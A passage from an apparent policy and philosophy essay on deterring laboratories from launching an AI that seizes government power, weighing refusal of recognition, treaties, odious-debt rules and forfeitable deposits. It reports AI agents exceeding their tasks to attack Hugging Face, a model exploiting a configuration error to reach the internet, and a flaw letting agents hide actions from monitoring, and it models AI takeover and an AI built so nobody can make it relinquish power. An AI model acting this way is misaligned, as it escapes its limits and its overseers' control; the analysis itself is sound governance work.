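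Gan doesn't present these percentages as measurements. He took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also partly built in a strong contest by setting its strength so that the laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. He reports that the median risk in surveys of AI researchers is 5% to 10%, but in his model the laboratories don't race at the assumed speed when the risk is below about 12%, however strong the contest.

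A sceptic can still draw on the general finding. A laboratory can win customers without governing anybody, so commercial competition would continue unchanged even if the public refused to recognise governing AIs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public while claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. Recognition would be a small incentive by comparison.

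Two features of Gan's model count against the sceptic, however. First, the size of the prize makes a large difference. When Gan cuts the prize by two-thirds, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If recognition made up 40% of the prize, as in the earlier example, his formulas imply that removing it would lower the chance to between 53% and 66%. Second, the laboratories in the model race to build powerful AI, but none of them seizes a government. A company with a huge legal market has a lot to lose from an illegal takeover, so the prospect of profit that makes it race may also be a reason not to launch.

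### Why the White House Accord leaves the race alone

Gan applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

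In the model, the laboratories keep racing because each gains as much from speed as it did before. Audits could still help by pushing them to do more safety work. If every laboratory raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But they would also race harder. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would lower the chance to 4%.

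A voluntary promise to slow down would not hold either, since each signatory would gain by breaking it. If just one laboratory kept the promise, its two rivals would slow only a little, and the industry would get 27% of the benefit of a rule that bound everyone. The model doesn't measure how well the audits would work, so it isn't evidence that they are useless. It does suggest that companies can win public and political approval by signing an agreement that doesn't change their main incentive.

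### People who ignore norms

During the 2022 argument about pivotal acts, in which a laboratory would use its AGI to shut down every competing project, one defender argued, as the sceptics do, that people who want to seize power will do so whether or not others approve. A norm against seizing power therefore binds only those who care about humanity's future. The defender preferred a norm that a well-meaning team should act if it happened to find itself with such an AI. Good teams would then not need to race one another, because each would be content for another good team to win, and they would have to race a bad team under either norm.

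If this is right, refusing recognition might stop only the more careful launchers. But the argument assumes that teams can tell which of them are good, and each of Tan's contenders calls only itself good. The defender also asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to misjudge the risk of acting. The unilateralist's curse is one reason, since the most optimistic team is the most likely to act.

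Norms can also restrain people who don't share them. A director who doesn't care about the constitution still needs engineers, bankers and army officers, and some of them do care about it.

### What the laboratories did in 2026

Nobody has launched a governing AI, so the closest evidence about motives is how laboratories reacted in 2026 when their systems began breaking into other people's computers. In July, AI agents at OpenAI went beyond their assigned task and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In September, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

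If fear of rivals alone had determined OpenAI's decisions, it would have kept going, especially since Karpf judged that Anthropic was beating it at the time. Something else also mattered to the company, perhaps public anger, lawsuits, customers, or alarm at what its systems were doing, but the pauses don't show which.

They also did little to slow OpenAI. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting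 its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The company evidently cared enough about outside opinion to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, but it decided for itself when it was safe to resume training, without waiting for anyone's permission.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in AI capabilities and blamed commercial incentives for making the risks worse. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then having companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally coordinating with other governments. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him.

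Amodei's essay gives the reasoning behind the saviour premium, that holding back from building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. Yet his growing fear led him to ask for a slowdown, whereas Tan's model predicts that he would hurry. His request is compatible with the model if he expects other developers to slow down too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he set the condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports keeping advanced chips from China. He wanted restraint among companies he could check on and a continued lead over China, which he could not check on.

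Others read the appeal as self-interest. Karpf points out that the appeal came from the leading company, which would keep its lead in a general slowdown, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety but says it is still racing to superintelligence and drawing others into the race. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the industry to Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

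The law and the President's views affected what the companies could do together. Amodei said that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the accord that the companies signed with him later that month did not cover speed. In November, Amodei turned to legislation, proposing principles for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His company still seems to need the state's approval, so its conduct can't show how it would behave if it had an AI that could overrule the state.

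### What Washington and Beijing agreed to

Governments can change the law, so they have less reason than companies to fear it. The American and Chinese governments talked about AI safety throughout the autumn while still competing. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Ahead of their November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

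The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that the Shenzhen meeting brought a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, days after Washington tightened restrictions on technology exports to China. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the same gathering of Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). None of the steps they agreed on limits how fast either country develops AI.

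This is mostly what the sceptics would predict of states that fear each other, but one reported agreement fits their view less well. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A governing AI that commanded an army by itself would break that understanding, giving the other side a stated ground for refusing to deal with it. But a state that expected its AI to win outright would not need to care about being refused.

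### What a launcher needs from other people

The main reply to the sceptics is that the launcher depends on other people for years before it has an AI that could replace them. It has to hire researchers, raise money, buy chips and stay on good terms with a government that could close it down. The American export restrictions show how much control a government has over the supply of chips. If the people it depends on expected that the public would never accept an AI that took power without authority, some would refuse to help, and investors would have to consider that their returns might be smaller than promised.

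Some evidence suggests that recruits, at least, have influence. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in telling this story, and thezvi suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The story also concerns ordinary safety practices, which are far easier to discuss openly than a planned takeover. A launcher could keep the plan from nearly everyone, though secrecy would make it harder to prepare ministries, soldiers and allies for the takeover.

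Ruling without acceptance is also harder. A ruler whom people regard as a usurper has to watch for officials who might sabotage orders, guard power stations and data centres, and punish those who refuse to pay taxes. A superintelligence might do this easily, but a steward would count its subjects' fear and imprisonment as harms, so it might well refuse to use the methods that would let it rule without acceptance. A launcher who really expects to put a steward in power therefore needs recognition more than one who would settle for a tyrant.

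People planning a launch may need less help from others by the time they are ready. Amodei was alarmed because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If these systems come to do most of the work, a few directors could prepare a launch with hardly any staff who might object. A public that wanted to discourage the directors would have to state its position while they still needed to recruit.

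## The case for pledging in advance to refuse recognition

A pledge never to recognise an AI that took power without authority would be a precommitment, a step that binds a later choice or creates a penalty for changing it. The pledge could deter a launch only if it were credible, meaning the public would still have reason to keep it once the AI was in power. Philosophers writing about ordinary coups have made the moral argument for such pledges, and much of the doubt about whether anyone would keep them comes from economists.

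### Making a coup less profitable

Under existing practice, whoever holds power in a country, even a general who seized it, can borrow in the country's name and sell its oil or minerals, and the buyers become the legal owners. The philosopher Thomas Pogge calls these entitlements the international borrowing and resource privileges. In *Achieving Democracy* (2001), he argues that they greatly increase the incentive to attempt a coup, especially in countries with large resource sectors. He cites an estimate by Leonard Wantchekon that a one percent rise in a country's dependence on primary exports makes authoritarian rule nearly 8 percent more likely. The estimate is consistent with his argument but does not prove it, because a ruler could also use oil money to stay in power without a coup.

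The borrowing privilege rests on the legal rule that governments must honour their predecessors' international commitments. Gulati and Panizza point out that this makes citizens liable even for loans a dictator spent on oppressing them, and that claims on the Russian Tsar's debt are still outstanding. A new democracy can't easily refuse to pay because, according to the Center for American Progress's *Protecting Democracy*, which draws on Pogge, banks and foreign governments would punish it and financial markets would shut it out.

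Pogge therefore wants young democracies to declare in advance that they will not honour a usurper's deals. One constitutional amendment would bar any future unconstitutional government from borrowing in the country's name. A second, quoted in *Pogge on global poverty* (2006), would let only "constitutionally democratic governments" transfer public property, and would forbid later governments to recognise ownership acquired from any other kind of government. Anyone who lent to a junta or bought its oil would then risk losing what they had lent or bought when democracy returned. Lenders would charge more or refuse to lend, so a coup would be worth less to the people planning it.

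A usurper could retaliate by refusing to pay the debts of the democracy it overthrew, which would make lenders wary of democracies too. Pogge suggests that the democracy could offer its future resource exports as collateral, so that a usurper could default only by giving up the exports. He also proposes a Democracy Panel to judge whether a government took power constitutionally, because other governments are unreliable judges. Some may find the usurper friendlier than its predecessor or may have helped it into power, and others may give in to pressure from stronger states.

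*Pogge on global poverty* objects that such plans need wide international support and will not easily get it. Pogge himself says that rich countries profit from cheap resources and from lending to whoever is in charge. He cites a hopeful precedent in the 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials, which ended most developed states' practice of letting their companies pay such bribes and even deduct them from their taxes. But he concedes that his own proposals would not serve those states' collective interests, as banning bribery may have done.

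A governing AI would enjoy similar privileges if foreign companies accepted its signature on contracts. In the earlier example, acceptance was worth 20 to the launcher. If disowning those contracts in advance removed 8 of that 20, the launch threshold would rise from 67% to about 70%, compared with 77% if nobody accepted the AI at all.

### Usurpation as a bar to legitimacy

Pogge argues from incentives, but one can also argue that a usurper has no right to rule. Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, calls a ruler legitimate if it is morally justified in making, applying and enforcing laws without a rival. Such a ruler must do a credible job of protecting the basic human rights of everyone it rules, and use methods that respect those rights. It must also not be a usurper, meaning one that came to power by wrongly deposing a legitimate ruler.

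A steward would pass the first two tests and fail the third. Buchanan adds that where a country has the institutions for democratic authorisation, only a government with that authorisation can be legitimate. The laboratory in the opening case bypassed a working parliament.

Holding a vote in the eleventh year might not help as much as the directors hope. Unlike Simmons, Buchanan does not think legitimacy depends on individual consent. He argues that nothing counts as political consent until someone has settled who takes part, what they are agreeing to and which act expresses agreement. He also argues that whoever settles those things must already be entitled to do so. If the AI chose the voters and wrote the question, the vote would presuppose the authority it was supposed to create. The directors would do better to return power to parliament and ask it to appoint the AI by law. That might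 remedy the usurpation if parliament could safely refuse, but if the pledge allowed this, the next launcher would know how to get around it.

Buchanan also separates a government's legitimacy from a right to be obeyed. People have good reasons to obey a law against murder whoever enforces it, even if they owe the government nothing. So people could refuse to recognise the AI and still follow its traffic laws and accept its vaccines.

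Under Buchanan's definition, however, someone who deposes an illegitimate ruler is not a usurper, so a laboratory that launched its AI in a dictatorship would pass the third test. A pledge based on that definition would leave many countries unprotected.

Buchanan's strict standard of justice for recognising states could exclude many countries, as his critic Chris Naticchia shows in *Recognizing States and Governments* (2005). He notes that when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the coalition against it included Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria, none of which met the standard. Kuwait didn't meet it either, since only about 3.5% of its population could vote. Naticchia would instead have states recognise whichever entities they need to work with to achieve peace and justice, even unjust ones. Under that rule, a steward would probably qualify for recognition on its first day.

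Naticchia says that Buchanan later lowered his standard and applied it only to new cases, which lets old tyrannies keep their privileges while better new governments are denied them. A steward could make the same complaint, since it would rule better than dozens of governments that are still recognized. A pledge could avoid part of the problem if it depended only on whether the AI took power lawfully, regardless of how just the old government was. China and the United States could both sign a pledge on those terms.

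### Whether incentives are the wrong kind of reason

If a demon threatens to torture you unless you admire him, you have a reason to try to admire him, but the threat does not make him admirable. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind, and a critic can object that the argument from racing relies on one too. If recognising a steward would encourage reckless laboratories, people have a reason to withhold recognition, but it does not follow that the steward lacks the right to rule.

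Buchanan's reply comes from his work on secession, the separation of a region from its state. In a 1997 article, he argued that knowing which groups have a moral right to leave is not enough to settle what international law should say about secession. A proposed rule must also be realistic, fit with the better parts of existing law, be acceptable to people from many cultures and avoid perverse incentives. If any region could leave after a majority vote, for example, governments would have a reason to deny regions self-government, since a regional parliament could organise the vote. States also follow rules when they grant recognition, so effects like these are the right kind of reason for choosing which rule to adopt.

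This answers the critic as far as recognition is concerned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* entry distinguishes being morally permitted to secede from having a claim-right to do so, which would oblige others not to interfere. Similarly, a steward might be morally permitted to govern without foreign states having any duty to exchange ambassadors with it. Those states could then refuse recognition as a deterrent without wronging the steward.

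But the reply does not show that the steward is illegitimate. Buchanan bases his conditions for legitimacy on a duty to help ensure that everyone has institutions that protect their basic rights. That duty explains why it is wrong to overthrow a decent government. It is less clear why it would still count against a steward that overthrew one ten years ago and has protected rights better than the old government did. People who make the pledge would do better to say that they will not grant the steward official standing than to say that it can never deserve any. Otherwise they may one day have to deny something they believe, and the steward could probably tell that they were being insincere.

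Incentives can also favour a less absolute pledge. Naticchia thinks that giving an unjust regime any benefits of recognition may weaken its incentive to improve, while offering it further benefits may strengthen that incentive. A public that had ruled out recognition forever could not offer it in return for an off switch or free elections. But keeping the offer open gives the next launcher hope of being recognised.

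### When an old wrong stops mattering

The charge of rewarding wrongdoers also arises in the debate over land that colonists took from indigenous peoples. In a 1992 essay, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that changing circumstances can supersede an injustice. Possession that was wrongful when it began may become permissible if, for instance, the population grows so much that justice now requires people to share the land. Critics could say that this gives thieves a reason to seize land and hold it until circumstances change.

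Waldron answered that there is no such moral hazard, because the original owners would have had to share the land even if nobody had stolen it. Their rights change because circumstances have changed, not because of the theft or the passing of time.

His answer gives a useful way to test later legitimation, by asking whether people would have had good reason to put the AI in charge if nobody had seized power. If a pandemic that only a superintelligence could manage broke out in the fifth year, an elected government might have handed over emergency powers anyway. Accepting the AI's rule during the pandemic would then give the launcher little it couldn't have gained lawfully.

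But the launcher's seizure would itself cause many of the changes that make a steward hard to replace. After ten years the old ministries would have closed, experienced officials would have retired, and hospitals would run on systems that only the AI understood. If those changes made the AI's rule rightful, a launcher would have a reason to bring them about as fast as possible. Even in the pandemic, the launcher would have secured the job for its own AI when a lawful government might have chosen another. Waldron's answer therefore rebuts the charge of rewarding racing only for a narrow kind of later legitimation.

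### Keeping the pledge once the AI rules well

Even if the moral case succeeds, the public still has to keep the pledge. Suppose a steward is in power and recognising it is worth 100 to the public, while refusing is worth 70 because refusal disrupts trade and makes the courts' rulings uncertain. Without a pledge, the public would recognise the steward. A pledge changes this only if breaking it would lower the value of recognition by more than 30. The launcher can work this out before launching, so if breaking the pledge would lower that value by only 10, the launcher will expect recognition and act as if there were no pledge.

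Even so, the public may badly want its pledge to be believed. Suppose it values having no launch at 60 and a catastrophe at −500. The laboratory from the earlier example that puts its chance of success at 70% launches if it expects acceptance and otherwise waits. If its estimate is right, the public gets an average of −80 from a launch (70% of 100, less 30% of 500) and 60 from waiting. A believable pledge is therefore worth 140 to the public beforehand, but after a successful launch the public will be tempted to break it to gain 30.

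The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this pattern in 1977. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. The government's best plan is to announce that it won't pay for dams and levees there. But once people have built houses, it does best to protect them, and people build because they expect this. The plan is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though the government's goals haven't changed and it has learned nothing new.

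*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) gives a similar condition for punishing a misaligned AI. In its simplest model, the AI wants zinc that people own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can accept a loss of H, or they can recover the zinc and punish the AI, which costs them C. They punish it only if C is less than H. The AI steals the zinc unless it expects to be punished.

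A steward makes this condition very hard to meet. Under good government, H, the loss to people from leaving the ruler unpunished, is small from day to day, and they gain a great deal. The better the AI rules, the less believable the threat to refuse recognition becomes. If refusing countries missed out on new medicines, the value of refusing might fall from 70 to 40, and the penalty for breaking the pledge would have to exceed 60. Against a bad ruler the pledge may be unnecessary, because people would want to refuse recognition anyway, although a tyrant could frighten them into granting it.

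Thompson also considers an AI much stronger than any government. It can evade or undo any sanction, so people would lose something by punishing it and achieve nothing, and they never do it. But his AI gives no weight to human welfare. A steward might care whether people accept it freely and might step down if they don't, and then refusal could work without hurting the steward at all. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that institutions coordinate people only while people accept them, and that people who come to see an arrangement as illegitimate resist it, work around it or withdraw. This is a more general reason to think refusal has some effect, but the AI they have in mind still depends on what people do, which may not be true of an AI that has replaced them.

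Something else has to make up the missing 30. The economist James Buchanan, not the philosopher discussed above, writes in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo* that personally making a commitment does not reduce anyone's economic motive to break it. It may constrain them ethically, but otherwise the law has to punish violations. Some citizens would be ashamed to break the pledge, and that would count towards the 30. People who were children when their parents made it would probably feel less shame.

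Reputation often gives people a reason to carry out a threat even when doing so hurts them. A government that refuses to pay a ransom loses a hostage but may discourage the next kidnapping. This reason for refusing recognition is weaker if the AI has worldwide power, because it could stop every later launch, leaving nobody to deter. The reason remains strong while the AI governs a single country and laboratories elsewhere are watching how the world responds.

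### Many states, each tempted to go first

Foreign governments would decide separately, and the first to recognise the AI could gain its favour. For example, suppose two states each get 70 if both refuse and 100 if both recognise it. If only one recognises it, that state gets 110, because it receives cheap energy and the best trade terms, and the other gets 60. The penalty for breaking the pledge would have to exceed 40 to stop the first defection. Once one state has defected, the other gains 40 by following it.

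Adding more states makes a united front less likely. If twenty states mattered and each independently had a 95% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all twenty kept theirs would be about 36%. Their decisions wouldn't be independent, though, since each state would watch the others, and if one defected, it could start a rush of defections.

Governments also have no settled habit of recognising rulers on principle. The Belfer Center's *Recognition* argues that political leaders weigh many interests and ideals with imperfect information, so they won't follow one consistent set of rules. International norms, such as respect for a state's autonomy and concern for human rights, can also conflict. A government that wanted to recognise the AI could easily find a respectable argument for doing so.

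If the first state to break the pledge were small, though, it could supply a port and a vote at the United Nations but perhaps not advanced chips. The pledge might therefore work reasonably well with only a few members if they controlled things the AI needed, and adding a hundred states without those resources would help little.

Even if a steward declined to play states against each other, the first country to recognise it would gain without any bribe, because a country that signed contracts with it would trade more with it than one that refused. Ordinary citizens face a harsher version of this problem, since someone who refuses to pay tax to the AI may go to prison without changing how it governs.

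### A launcher that binds itself first

Suppose the public would most like an elected government with the AI as its adviser, and that refusing recognition might bring this about. The public values that outcome at 120, recognising the AI at 100 and, as before, a failed refusal at 70. Refusing is then better than recognising whenever its chance of success is above 60%, and the public would refuse even without a pledge.

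A launcher could remove that chance by building the AI so that nobody, including its own directors, can order it to give up power. Refusal would be worth 70 again and recognition 100, and the directors could tell the public that they were sorry but could not change it. In the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, one driver uses the same tactic by throwing away the steering wheel in full view of the other.

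The public's one advantage is that it can act before there is an AI. If the public would already lose more than 30 by breaking its pledge, the launcher gains nothing by building an unyielding AI, because the public will refuse to recognise it anyway. But if both sides bind themselves and the launcher still goes ahead, people live indefinitely under a ruler they won't recognise, and both sides do worse than they would with recognition. The launcher also takes a larger risk by building an unyielding AI, since nobody could switch it off if it turned out to be misaligned.

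A gentler commitment might work better for the launcher. Thompson points out that rulers sometimes limit their own power so that subjects will invest more, and he thinks that even a misaligned AI might accept a fixed tax schedule or due process before taking property. A launcher could build in such limits and offer them to the public in return for recognition. The limits would make the AI safer to live under, which would also make the pledge harder to keep. If they made recognition worth 120 instead of 100, the pledge would hold only if breaking it meant losing more than 50.

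### Treaties, constitutions, statutes and contracts

Several legal measures could penalize breaking the pledge or take the decision away from those who would be tempted to break it.

| Device | Trigger | Enforcer | Prospects against a superintelligent ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A panel finds that an AI took power unlawfully | Other member states | Fair while the AI governs one country, poor if it governs most of them |
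| Constitutional clause | An AI governs without an appointment under the constitution | Courts and officials at home | Poor, because the AI could control both |
| Automatic statute | A listed event, such as an AI commanding the army without a law that allows it | Banks and agencies that freeze assets and void decrees | Fair abroad, poor at home |
| Disowned contracts | Someone finances an unauthorised AI or signs a contract with it | Lenders and suppliers who fear losing their money, and later the courts | Works mainly before the launch |

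A treaty would give the decision to governments outside the AI's control. Members could agree to suspend an AI government from international bodies, as the African Union does with governments that take power in coups. They could also refuse to accept its title to anything it seized, as the United States did for conquered land under the Stimson doctrine. A panel like Pogge's could determine whether the AI had seized power, so that no member could claim to be unsure. To deter defection, the treaty could require trade penalties against any member that recognized the AI government. But the other members would have to be willing to impose them, and they would also be tempted to recognize it.

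A constitutional clause refusing recognition would bind the country where the launch took place. It would give judges and soldiers a lawful ground for disobeying the AI in the first hours, when that might still matter. Later, the AI could appoint new judges or organise an amendment. Human governments also amend constitutions. Germany changed its constitutional rules on public finance in March 2025, as Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Limiting Democracy* (2025) notes, although those rules exist to restrain future governments.

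Permanent clauses also face a democratic objection. Tremmel argues in *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (2017) that everyone who lives under a constitution should be able to influence its basic laws. A clause that nobody could repeal would deny that influence to the people who had to live with the steward and suffer the consequences of refusing it.

The debate over secession suggests a compromise. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a constitution should not include a right to secede, because unhappy minorities would threaten to leave instead of working through democratic politics. Allen Buchanan replied that a constitution could allow secession but make it difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ethiopia, whose constitution requires two supermajorities and a waiting period. A country could likewise allow recognition of an unauthorised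 AI only after two supermajorities and a ten-year wait.

Such a wait would deter less than a permanent refusal. If the launcher's directors discount the future at 7% a year, recognition ten years late is worth about 10 to them instead of 20. Their launch threshold would be about 71%, roughly halfway between the thresholds for immediate acceptance and for no acceptance. The compromise would at least give later generations a lawful way to change their minds, provided the AI did not run the votes.

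Foreign legislatures could pass a statute that automatically requires banks to freeze the launcher's assets as soon as its AI takes command of an army, so that no one has to make a brave decision in a crisis. Kydland and Prescott suggested that changes to economic rules take effect only after a two-year delay, and a similar delay would stop a legislature from repealing the statute in the week it was needed. The trigger is harder to write, because ministers might come to follow an AI's advice every time without ever formally giving it command. A trigger broad enough to catch that kind of takeover could also freeze the assets of a company whose software a ministry had bought lawfully.

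Disowning contracts depends least on anyone's later courage. The usual model is the doctrine of odious debt, which arose after the Spanish-American War, when the United States argued that neither it nor Cuba should have to repay debts that Cuba's colonial rulers had run up in Cuba's name. The reasoning is that a country shouldn't have to repay such debts, just as a person doesn't have to repay money that someone else fraudulently borrowed in her name. The doctrine came up again in 2003, when American officials suggested that Iraq might not owe Saddam Hussein's debts.

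The doctrine does not fit a steward well. As *Odious Debt* explains it, a debt is odious if the ruler incurred it without the people's consent and did not use it for their benefit. A steward would borrow without consent but spend the money on hospitals and power stations, so its debts would not meet the second condition. Pogge's amendments would still cover those debts, because the amendments depend on how the ruler came to power, not on how it spends the money.

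*Odious Debt*, by the economists Seema Jayachandran and Michael Kremer, proposes that an international body declare a regime odious in advance, with the declaration applying only to later loans. If the body could cancel old loans, it would be tempted to cancel legitimate ones to help poor countries, and lenders would avoid those countries altogether. An advance declaration is also largely self-enforcing. A company that breaks an ordinary trade embargo can make a good profit, but a bank that lends to a regime after the declaration risks the next government lawfully refusing to repay.

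A group of states could declare now that their courts will not enforce any claim against a country that arises from financing an unauthorised launch of a governing AI or from trading with the AI afterwards. This could deter investors even if they weren't certain that the courts would keep to it. Suppose an investor wants an expected return of at least 110 on a stake of 100, and a launcher with a 60% chance of success offers 200 if it wins. The expected return is 120, so the investor accepts. If the declaration creates a 20% chance that the claim will be worthless even after a successful launch, the expected return falls to 96 and the investor declines.

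The declaration works against an ordinary dictator because dictators fall and their successors have to decide whether to pay. A superintelligent ruler might never have a successor. It could pay its backers for as long as it governed, and the declaration would worry only backers who thought the AI might lose power or who needed a foreign court to collect. Investors in a large AI company are also mostly investing in its ordinary business, so they would withhold money because of the declaration only if they thought a takeover was likely enough to affect the value of their shares.

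## The case for accepting the AI and penalising its launcher

A pledge to refuse recognition is hard to keep because refusing would hurt the public too. A middle view penalises only the launcher. People keep the AI if it rules well, but whoever put it in power loses office, wealth and possibly freedom.

In the earlier example without a rival, a successful launch was worth 50 to the launcher with acceptance and 30 without it. Suppose people accept the AI, but courts strip the directors of their control and profits and send some of them to prison, so success is worth only 10 to them. The launch threshold is then 100/110, or about 91%, compared with 77% when the public refuses to recognise the AI. Punishing a few directors would also harm the public much less than shutting out a steward, which makes the threat easier to believe. This works only if someone is still able to punish the directors.

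### Kant on revolutions that succeed

Kant thought revolution was always wrong, because people who overthrow their ruler destroy the only authority that can settle their disputes by law. But in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he argued that once a revolution has succeeded, everyone has a duty to obey the new government, even though it began unlawfully. The reasoning is similar, since a second revolution to undo the first would leave people without law again.

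This pairing is a weak deterrent on its own. A rebel who wins can claim everybody's obedience instead of being treated as a traitor, so a launcher who expected this treatment would put its effort into making the takeover irreversible. Kant recognised that the outcome strongly influences how people judge an uprising. In a 1793 essay, he remarked that if the uprisings that gave Switzerland, the Netherlands and Britain their constitutions had failed, readers of history would regard the execution of their leaders as a deserved punishment.

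However, people can have a duty to obey a new order without having to pardon its founders. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) Kant wrote that if a violent revolution produced a better constitution, nobody could rightly take the people back to the old one, even though those who took part deserved to be punished as rebels while the revolution lasted. He did not explain who could punish them afterwards, and he recognised no court above the ruler in power. This problem is easier to solve when the ruler is an AI, because the AI and the directors who launched it are separate parties. The AI could govern and still let the ordinary courts try the directors.

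### Breaking the law openly and waiting for a verdict

The legal scholar Oren Gross has proposed something close to this for elected governments. In his 2003 article *Chaos and Rules*, he would let officials break the law when they believe it is the only way to save the country from a disaster, provided that they openly admit what they have done. The public can then ratify the act through a pardon, a law that protects the officials from liability, or a jury's refusal to convict. It can also vote them out, sue them or prosecute them. Gross expects that officials, because they can't be sure of the verdict, will break the law only when they think the need is great enough to risk their own careers and freedom.

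Suppose a launcher expects a 50% chance of ratification, worth 50, and a 50% chance of rejection followed by prison, worth −20. Success is then worth 15 on average, and the launch threshold is about 87%. An uncertain verdict that could lead to prison would deter this launcher more than certain non-recognition, as long as the launcher has to submit to the verdict.

A country can forgive a person without approving the act, as an American case shows. In 1799 Captain George Little of the US Navy seized a Danish ship under orders that went further than the law allowed. The Supreme Court ruled in 1804 that he personally owed the owners damages, and Congress later reimbursed him. The limit on seizures stayed in place, and Little had to wait years to learn whether he would have to pay the damages himself.

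Gross's critics doubt that the verdict would usually be so uncertain. Frightened people tend to approve of what their government does in a crisis, and officials know it. When Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army and navy in 1861 without Congress's authority, he told Congress he had trusted it to ratify this readily, and it did so within weeks. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus objects that officials who can count on approval are in effect free of the law. Many officials also avoid confessing. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials who wanted harsh interrogation methods obtained secret legal opinions that the methods were lawful. Gross replies that writing emergency powers into law also has a serious fault, because those powers tend to outlast the emergency, whereas an admitted breach leaves the ordinary rule intact.

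His model fits a governing AI worst when the public gives its verdict. The officials it describes answer to voters and jurors they do not control, but a superintelligence would have had ten years to influence both. An immediate vote would be freer, but people would have no record to judge. A laboratory that spent months preparing its launch also could not plausibly claim that it had no time to ask for approval first.

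### A deposit that the launcher loses

Tan's remedies for the race do not depend on a later verdict. In one, a regulator would make each contender hand over a large sum before deployment. An independent custodian would hold the money, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond, and return it after a safe deployment. A contender that deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the money, whether or not anything went wrong.

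Suppose two states are racing to deploy an AGI that has an 80% chance of being aligned. Deployment costs 20, and ruin would cost each state 100. A state will deploy to avoid coming second once a working AGI is worth 20/0.8, or 25, to it. The possible loss from ruin doesn't affect that choice, because the state bears it whichever of them deploys. For the two states together, ruin would cost 200, so deployment is worth the risk only once a working AGI is worth 75. Tan asks what liability would raise the leader's threshold from 25 to 75. If the leader pays only when its AGI proves misaligned, the liability must be 200, twice what ruin costs one state. A 20% chance of paying 200 adds an expected cost of 40, which raises the threshold to (20 + 40)/0.8, or 75.

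That calculation does not quite match the scheme Tan describes. In his equation, the leader pays only if its AGI is misaligned, but in his text it forfeits the deposit after any uncertified launch. A penalty for misalignment would never fall on someone who had launched a steward, whereas the forfeit would. Because the leader is sure to lose the deposit, it could also be much smaller than the penalty for misalignment. A sure loss of 40 has the same effect on timing as a one in five chance of paying 200.

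The launcher has to hand over the money before the launch because there may be no independent court left to collect it afterwards. In the earlier example without a rival, a launcher that can hold on to power gets 30 by ruling without acceptance. It won't submit to a punishment that leaves it with less than that, so threats of prison cannot raise its threshold above 77%. But if it has deposited 20 in advance and forfeits it by launching, success brings a gain of only 10 and catastrophe a loss of 120, which raises the threshold to 120/130, or about 92%.

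Launchers won't volunteer the deposit, so a government would have to demand it earlier, perhaps as a condition of buying large numbers of chips or training a very large model. The rule for forfeiting it would also have to change for a governing AI, because a safety certificate is not permission to govern. The custodian should keep the deposit whenever a company's system takes over public powers without a lawful appointment. The custodian would also have to be outside the AI's reach, which is possible if the AI governs one country but doubtful if it governs the world.

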